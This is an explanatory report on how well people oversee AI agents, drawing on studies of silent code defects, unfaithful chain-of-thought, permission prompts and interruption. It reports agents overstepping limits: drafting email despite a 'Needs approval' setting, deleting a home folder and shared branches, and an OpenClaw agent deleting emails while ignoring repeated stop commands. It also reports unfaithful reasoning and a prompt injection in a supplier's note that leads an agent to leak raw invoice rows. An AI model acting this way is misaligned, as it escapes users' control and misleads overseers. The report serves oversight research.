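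Participants readily identified the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they fixed 28, or 39%. That rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed one of them 8% of the time and another 75%. The rate rose with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, so practice in delegating did not seem to teach people how to check the work.

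Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 that the program met every requirement. After seeing how their solutions to the first three tasks had fared, they fixed more silent defects in the next three (51%, up from 28%), but their confidence hardly changed. Their sense of how thorough they had been was more useful. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they had succeeded. Successful tasks also took longer, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair.

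In 65 of the 71 cases of failure, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but much of this activity could not have revealed the defect. One task was to add up a member's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again showed nothing wrong, and neither did testing a cancelled charge. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would have exposed the error, because the code would have given a balance of $50 instead of zero.

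Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got. In 23 attempts, participants did only generic checking, such as rerunning an example or telling the agent to check its work. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those attempts produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35, the participant saw the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. In four more, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it. The remaining 26 ended in a repair. There were two other repairs, one from a generic check and one from reading the code directly.

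A passing test shows only that the program handled the cases in the test. To evaluate the work, a user has to think of a way it could be wrong, find a case that would expose the fault, and understand the result. Many participants relied on the agent to think of what could be wrong. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write the tests. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement may well write tests with the same misunderstanding. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found that the program failed.

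A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but a single correct result afterward seemed to undo much of that effect. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

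The traveller's equivalent of the passing test is the airline's confirmation email. It shows her that the booking is valid, her name is spelled correctly and the price is under budget, but none of that would reveal that the ticket is for the wrong week. She would have to compare the dates with the conference organisers' website, and she would do so only if she thought the agent might have used an old invitation.

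### An audit after the fact

Experts can do better when they know what method the agent should use. In an audit that Passi and Singh observed, a laboratory team caught the fruit-fly error, in which an agent used one fly to represent the whole group. The team ran the agent on a standard task without watching it work, then examined its output, traces and logs. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, knew the laboratory's standard method and saw that the agent had skipped a step. A reviewer who asked only whether the agent's approach seemed sensible might have missed the error, since the agent had analysed the right recordings and produced a tidy file with plausible numbers.

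Another task in the same laboratory shows what an expert can check quickly and what they can still miss. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. It would calculate the speed of each leg tip from its position in every frame of a video, smooth out the noise and label the leg as in stance when the speed was below 20 millimetres a second. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to line them up with a second file that marks the walking periods.

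Ryo's first check was a simple graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If both lines rise together, Ryo can see in seconds, without reading any code, that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

The graph does not show every error. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language common in laboratories, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between the two without correcting for this will shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without an error message, and on the graph the legs still alternate and the shaded walking periods look about right. A reviewer would have to suspect the error and compare some labels with the video to find it.

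Ryo could do this work because checking agents was his research project and fly movement was his field. Most users have neither the time nor the expertise to repeat it for each task. Asking the agent how it reached its result would be easier, but Passi and Singh consider that a poor substitute for a usable record, and research on models' reasoning supports their view.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

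Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. It can be fluent, relevant and even correct without being faithful. For example, a manager who hires someone out of friendship can later give good professional reasons for the choice.

A common test is to give a model a hint and see whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In the rest,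 the reader saw an argument for the answer with no sign of the hint.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of this field, describes an Anthropic study that traced the internal steps behind the answers of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a prompt supplied an answer to a difficult problem, the model sometimes invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support it. The researchers could see this in their map of the model's internal computation, but not in the text it wrote. This is a reason for users not to suggest an answer in their questions. If a user asks "The flight on the 12th is the best option, isn't it?", the agent may justify that flight, when "Which flight is best?" would have led it to compare the options.

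The influence can also come from what the model already believes. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the experimenters measured agents' beliefs on each topic, then gave them identical numbers to analyse while changing the topic the numbers were said to describe. In all three subject areas, agents most often reached a positive conclusion when the topic fitted their beliefs, and least often when it conflicted with them. Some agents also changed their method of analysis depending on the topic. Letting prior knowledge affect a conclusion isn't necessarily a fault, since a sensible analyst demands more evidence for a surprising claim. But an agent's beliefs rarely appear in the record of its work, so a reviewer cannot tell how much of the conclusion came from the data.

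*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports a mismatch between reasons and actions that is distinct from unfaithfulness. The agents carried out the decisions they announced, but drew the wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. A user who only checks that the agent did what it proposed would miss such an error, because the proposal itself doesn't follow from the reasoning. The measured rate of inconsistency varied by a factor of about ten depending on how the researchers extracted the agent's decision from its text, which is a reason for caution about statistics in this field.

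The review also describes evidence that answers depend more on the written reasoning when a problem needs more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically to reason. A model can easily use a hint about a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it can't easily do a long calculation that way. The written reasoning for a demanding task may therefore be more informative than the hint experiments suggest. But users may not see all of it, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) documents differences between what openly available models write while thinking and what they put in their answers.

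A user can allow for this by trusting some parts of a trace more than others. An entry that the software records automatically, such as the address an email went to, is evidence of what happened. The model's explanation of why it sent the email is closer to testimony, and is worth checking against something else. Looking directly at the result gives better evidence than either. In the pizza order, the participant could have counted the items in the basket.

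### Explanations of choices that have no right answer

A sufficiently careful reviewer could have found the errors described so far. Much professional work also involves choosing between defensible options, where an honest, well-argued explanation can itself weaken the user's independent judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

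In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, analysts had to recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. Along the way, they made four decisions about how to analyse the data, each with two reasonable options. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned a preference.

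Analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. A coin flip had set the agent's preference, so analysts who ignored it would have agreed with it about half the time, whatever their own views. For people who had already taken a position, the agent's preference raised the probability of switching by 53 percentage points.

The study shows that the user's approval added little independent judgment, since the same person would probably have approved the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. But the 86% is not an error rate, because both options were defensible, and an analyst with no strong view may lose little by accepting a good argument for one of them. The study also does not distinguish people who were convinced from people who went along without being convinced.

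Those technical choices affected the final recommendations. The agent's preferences on the four decisions were set by coin toss, yet they alone were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's direct advice on what to recommend had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An analyst might therefore resist the agent's advice on what to conclude but still reach its conclusion by accepting its advice on how to handle the data.

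Asking the analysts afterwards would not have revealed this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who questioned such an analyst would hear a qualified person defend the recommendation competently, and could easily mistake that defence for a second opinion.

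### When explanations do help

Explanations can help users catch an agent's mistakes if they make checking the work easier than redoing it. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this condition in five experiments with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On difficult mazes, an explanation such as a highlighted route made them less likely to accept a wrong answer, because checking whether a line hits a wall takes less effort than solving the maze. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference because participants could find the exit themselves about as quickly as they could check the route.

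The timing of an explanation also affects how often people accept wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw an explanation immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem for companies that sell convenience. De Jong and colleagues (2025), cited by Dissanayake and colleagues, reduced overreliance by giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to complete the reasoning themselves.

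Mazes and meals are much simpler than an agent's work. A highlighted route contains everything needed to check it, but an agent's trace may omit the source it should have opened. Even so, the same principle explains what went well in the Microsoft studies. Participants valued highlights that led them to a small detail on a crowded page and links to the original website. They went wrong when they accepted the agent's account of the process, or its ticks, as proof.

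An explanation that directs the user to evidence is useful even if the model's stated reasons aren't its real ones, because she can check the evidence herself. For the Lisbon trip, the agent could show the dates from the organisers' website next to the dates on the ticket. The traveller would see that they were a week apart, even if the agent's account of how it chose the flight was wrong.

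## Do permission prompts stop harmful actions?

A permission prompt lets the user review a tool call before it runs, when a refusal can still prevent harm. Many commercial agents depend on these prompts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI, and four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. But in a test with 1,053 people, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. Prompts fail when they leave out information the user needs or when people stop reading them.

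### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

Anthropic's Claude Code does much of its work by running commands in a shell, the text interface through which programmers control a computer. The example permission prompt in Anthropic's documentation has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell), a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. Below that is the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can say yes, say yes and not be asked again about commands that begin the same way, switch to automatic mode, or say no.

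To answer a permission prompt well, the user has to work out several things that aren't on the screen. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's files define as its test, and the agent may have edited those files a few minutes earlier. She also has to judge whether the task needs the command, what else it could affect and whether she could undo it. She can do this at a glance in a familiar project, but a long, unfamiliar command may take several minutes to understand.

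Small details can determine whether a command is harmful. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". In a shell, a bare tilde stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted that folder instead. The safe version of the command would have differed by a backslash or a pair of quotation marks. In another example, a user who asked to replace one word in a file had to read a small shell script, which began by checking whether the file existed, before approving the edit.

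Even an expert who reads every character of a command may not be able to tell what it will do. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, a common command for building a program, in a project that includes a software package an attacker has tampered with. The package's build script reads the user's login key and changes her shell's settings without displaying anything. The prompt would show only the build command, which she has probably approved many times.

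A prompt can also describe an action accurately without showing that the user has already forbidden its result. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, she would have to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

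Some actions produce no prompt. By default, Claude Code doesn't ask before running certain commands that only read or search files, so a user may not be consulted until the agent tries to act on what it has read. Michael and Roesner set an email service connected to the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

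### What a 97% approval rate proves

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them.

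Permission prompts may well stop harmful actions, but the approval rate is weak evidence that they do. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9% of prompts, while someone who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. These rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, and both are higher than the rate among Claude Code's actual users.

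We can learn little more from the 3% of prompts that users refuse. If users refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts and only one of the 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of the refusals had another reason, such as an unnecessary command or a user who changed her mind. The dangerous command could be among the 30 refused or the 970 approved. An approval rate of 97% would show carelessness only if well over 3% of the prompts deserved a refusal, and Anthropic doesn't report what share did. Many users have also set rules that let entire types of commands run without a prompt, which changes the mix of prompts used to calculate the rate.

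Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with how users respond to the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 39% of which they reject. This shows that users do not accept everything the agent puts in front of them, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so a user can compare it with what she wanted, and she may reject a safe plan because she would prefer a different approach. She seldom has a preference about whether the agent lists the files in a folder. The gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates could mean that users read plans more carefully, that plans contain more to object to, or both.

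A tester can distinguish careful review from habitual approval only by knowing the right answer in advance. This requires a seeded test, in which the tester places a known bad item among ordinary ones and records whether the reviewer stops it.

### The test with planted commands

Anthropic ran such a test before it made automatic mode the default in Claude Code on several of its plans. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its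 automated reviewer, the model that checks each action in automatic mode.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

| | Human refused | Human approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
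| **Automated reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Automated reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Both reviewers caught 137 commands, and neither caught 110. A human checking only the commands that the automated reviewer let through would have caught 6 of 116, or about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% for the automated reviewer alone to 89.6%. A useful automated reviewer also lets through nearly all the harmless commands, so the human would have had to read almost as many prompts as before to find those six.

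People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. This may be because commands that look harmless to a model also tend to look harmless to a person. If so, the two are not independent safeguards, and multiplying their error rates would underestimate how often both miss a harmful command.

The calculation assumes that a person would pay as much attention after an automated check as the testers did without one. She might pay more attention if someone told her which commands were doubtful, or less because she would expect the check to have caught any serious problem.

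### Fatigue within a session

The testers became less likely to stop a dangerous command as the session went on. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate did not change with session length.

The testers may have made some of the late refusals without recognising the danger. If they refused ordinary prompts as often as Claude Code's users do, they would have refused about 3% of the planted commands anyway, which is only slightly below the late rate of 5%.

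Approval fatigue would explain this decline, but the test cannot show that any individual's attention fell. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the test compares people who saw it early with different people who saw it late. The late group was limited to people who had answered at least 50 prompts, and it may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. A stronger test would plant several commands in each session and compare each person's earlier and later responses.

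Part of the effect called "fatigue" may instead be learning. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too. A break would help a tired tester, but not one who has learned that reading prompts is a waste of time. Removing most of the harmless prompts would help her, because those she still saw would be more likely to need a decision.

### How far the result can be trusted

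The 13.6% has a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is how closely the testers resembled people using an agent for their own work.

The study probably made people look less careful than they are. Testers were working on strangers' code in an environment built for the study. Carelessness was fairly reasonable there, since they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command and there was little of value to destroy. Someone working on her own project would also recognise its important files and notice a command that did not belong.

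Other features probably made people look more careful. The testers knew that someone was watching their performance. The planted commands were clearly dangerous and may have been unrelated to the task, since they replaced an ordinary prompt partway through the session. Real dangers are often subtler and can look like part of the job. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of a project's code. The agent moved to delete copies on the shared server as well, though the user may have meant only those on her own machine.

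The catch rate could be lower in daily use than in the test, which planted one dangerous command among several dozen prompts in each session. Most users probably meet dangerous prompts far less often, and people find it harder to spot something they almost never see. The rate could also be higher, because the testers never suffered from a mistake, and a developer who has lost a day's work to an agent may read the next prompts more closely.

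Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the test to explain why it was replacing human approval with its own product. It designed both the prompt and the automated reviewer. Clearly dangerous commands should be the easiest for such a reviewer to catch, and an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that 0.4% of ordinary actions by its own staff were wrongly blocked, so this reviewer was not simply refusing everything.

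These limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to reverse it for clearly dangerous commands, because the human catch rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the automated reviewer's. The test doesn't show how well a careful person would do. Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier post that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully, and the August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people read a few important prompts much more carefully than the testers read theirs.

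### Independent experiments

Hossain and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what careful readers can do. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them about malicious requests. The experiment tested four prompts, each with 20 of the volunteers.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
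|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details, such as the file and the recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same information, arranged to show what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

These volunteers had no other work to do, the session lasted about 20 minutes and half the requests were malicious, yet with the conventional prompt they approved more than half of the unsafe ones. Inattention is unlikely to explain most of these approvals, because people with the same task approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt contained more information. In the invoice example, the fullest version quoted the instruction to send summary totals only and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but readers still had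 to work out that this broke the instruction.

It is fairly clear that adding information to a prompt helps, but not that arranging it better does. The last two prompts contained identical facts, and after statistical adjustment the better arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. Of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, 7 were approved with each prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

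More informative prompts also take more time and effort. Answering 100 conventional prompts at the median pace would take about 27 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for the prompt with the fewest unsafe approvals. Participants found both of the more informative prompts considerably more demanding and refused more legitimate requests when using them. Suppose a user answers 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous, and behaves as participants did in the experiment. With the conventional prompt, she would refuse about 83 legitimate requests and have a 45% chance of stopping the dangerous one. With the prompt that had the fewest unsafe approvals, she would refuse about 142 and have a 76% chance. In practice, she would probably not stay that careful through hundreds of harmless requests.

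People without a software background can also do better than Anthropic's testers. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants had to approve or block each of 18 everyday actions, all described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and participants blocked 59.6% of those.

The experiments differed in what counted as a bad action and in how often one appeared, so these figures don't show that volunteers and non-developers are better reviewers than professional testers. But the results all fit one explanation, which is that people catch more when problems are frequent, when the prompt describes consequences they understand, and when judging requests is their only task. A developer trying to finish a feature, who sees mostly harmless shell commands, has none of these advantages.

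Expertise does not reliably make up for that. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people carry out realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and in some scenarios technical experts were more susceptible than others. Li and colleagues attribute this to experts' trust in the agent's process, which drew their attention away from the content. The experiment tested whether people noticed deception in general, not how they answered permission prompts, so its catch rate is not comparable with the others. Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased users' trust in the agent. The effective warnings interrupted the task and made the claim easy to check.

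### How practitioners say they decide

Software practitioners describe many of the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Some looked only for a particular detail, such as a file name.

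Participants rarely decide by fully analyzing the command. They mostly check whether the action only reads or can change something, whether they expected it, and whether it fits the task. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow an action that only reads, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. An unexpected request made 63.6% more careful. Over half said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative control of a machine (56.1%). One interviewee, who recalled an agent asking to delete the computer's entire C drive, wanted a reason for any deletion and preferred to carry it out personally.

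These rules of thumb would stop many obvious disasters, but they work less well against the cases described earlier. Running `cargo build` and sending a report to the auditor are both expected actions that fit the task. Even read-only access carries risk, because an agent has to read a password file before it can leak it.

The interviews also suggest why people stop applying their own rules. One practitioner found careful approval "exhausting", and another said it defeated the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the sandbox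 works. Deadlines also led people to pay less attention, but they don't limit what the agent can reach.

People probably overstate their own attentiveness, but many developers in a larger survey still admitted to lapses. In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

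Developers who checked the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful about its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The result gives little support to the hope that warning stories will solve the problem, though the survey can't show whether awareness makes people careless, because it doesn't establish which came first.

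Wu and colleagues point out that approving an action without close review is not always a mistake, because some actions are familiar and low-risk. Developers may also focus on the agent's output instead of the prompts. More than half (57%) said they watched the output and stepped in when necessary, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Like the users who reject 39% of plans, these developers were mainly checking whether the agent was doing what they wanted. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether attention falls as prompts accumulate, but list it as a hypothesis for future studies.

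Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without looking. They may simply be more careful people, or a diff may give them something specific to check, which a command such as `npm test` does not.

Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person who clicks "yes" 40 times may be tired, in a hurry or used to the question. A product that learned from those clicks would give the agent broader permission based on approvals the user had barely considered.

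## Can users interrupt or undo an agent's actions in time?

Refusing an action before it runs is the user's best chance to prevent harm. Once the agent is acting, the user can still interrupt it or undo what it has done. Interruption works best when the damage comes in many small steps and someone is watching, but it is almost useless against a single command that wipes a database in seconds. Whether the user can recover depends mostly on precautions someone took beforehand.

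### The steps of an intervention

To stop an agent partway through a task, a user has to notice that something is happening, understand it, decide whether to intervene, and press a button or type a command. The system then has to halt the agent. The agent usually keeps working until all these steps are complete, so a delay at any of them adds to the damage.

Suppose the agent tidying the Lisbon traveller's inbox makes one tool call every 3 seconds. She takes 10 seconds to notice that messages are disappearing, 20 to work out why, 5 to decide what to do and 2 to press stop, and the software takes 3 seconds to respond. In those 40 seconds, the agent completes 13 calls. If each call moves 50 messages, she has 650 to sort out.

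She would do better to press stop as soon as something looks odd and investigate afterwards. That cuts the delay to 15 seconds, or five calls and 250 messages. She will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong, but work on an inbox can safely wait while she reads the trace. Stopping in the middle of a payment is riskier, because she may not know whether the airline has charged her card.

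### Takeover times in cars and aircraft

The 20 seconds in this example is an assumption, but research on automated driving suggests that it is plausible. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on cars that ask the driver to take back control. It defines takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis it cites, which covered 520 cases, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a warning period based on the average would leave them too little time.

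A driver can turn the wheel before she understands the traffic around her. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people needed to watch 7 to 20 seconds of video of a three-lane road to successfully reproduce the positions of the cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. The best length of warning depends on the goal. In studies cited by *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning and most safely with 7, but understood the situation best with 16 to 30.

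Danger can also increase after a person takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of drivers on real roads taking over from systems that steer and control speed under supervision. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the vehicles came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before, as measured by the time they would take to collide at their current speeds. Drivers often took over because the gap was already shrinking, and brakes take time to work, so this result does not mean that they reacted badly.

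Surprise makes people slower and less accurate. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports a test in which 18 pilots faced a stall, a sudden change in the wind and an engine failure on take-off. They responded more slowly and made more mistakes in following the correct procedure when the event was unexpected. Pilots rehearse these emergencies, whereas most people who use an agent have never practised stopping one.

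In some ways, the user of an agent has a harder task than the driver. A driver knows how to drive, is usually facing the road and has only a few possible responses. The traveller may be in another room, and may return to a list of unfamiliar commands. Most takeover experiments also begin with an alarm, but nothing prompts an agent to sound one when it has misunderstood its task. Even in cars, the alarm can come too late. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars signalled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

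The driver's task is harder in one respect, because a car cannot stop safely on a motorway while its driver thinks, whereas most agents can pause safely. The driving figures therefore cannot predict how many seconds an agent's user will need, but they show that understanding a situation can take several times as long as reacting to it. That is a good reason to let users pause an agent before they know exactly what is wrong.

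### When users of a coding agent interrupt it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best evidence on how often users interrupt an agent in everyday work. It analysed use of Claude Code turn by turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes.

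Experienced users let the agent do more without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, and the same number of completed turns, by cause. These were the most common reasons:

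| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
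| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these interruptions were part of working together on a task, and few look like emergencies. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories do not show how many.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When an agent asks a question, the user doesn't have to notice the problem herself, and the agent waits while she thinks. But an agent can ask only about doubts it has recognised. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

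Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a shift from checking each action beforehand, as beginners do, to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, as experienced users do. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analysed records of real users' sessions with coding agents, offers some independent support. Users often interrupted just as the agent moved from planning to carrying out the plan, when a correction can still save a lot of work. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people can intervene less without getting worse results, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

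The same figures could also mean that supervision is becoming looser. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and that number doesn't show whether they were watching. Their turns may also last longer, which gives them more time to interrupt. If turns averaged one minute for beginners and two minutes for experienced users, interruption rates of 5% and 9% would mean 5 interruptions per 100 minutes of agent work for beginners and 4.5 for experienced users.

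Two other complications, according to Anthropic, are that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The users who interrupt may also be different from those who have turned on automatic approval, so some experienced users could be watching closely while others have stopped looking.

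To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare the same users' sessions with and without automatic approval over time, on tasks of similar length and difficulty. They would also need to know which of the agent's actions were harmful, how many of those the user stopped, and how quickly. A test with errors planted among the agent's actions would provide this information. Experienced users who have moved to active monitoring should catch at least as many planted errors as they did when they approved every action, while users whose supervision has loosened should miss more or catch them only after the damage is done.

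### A stop command that did not work

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to its user, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. Her screenshot, described by Willison (2026) on his weblog, shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. She did most of what a supervisor should do, noticing the problem, understanding enough to object and acting within about a minute, but her messages did not stop the agent.

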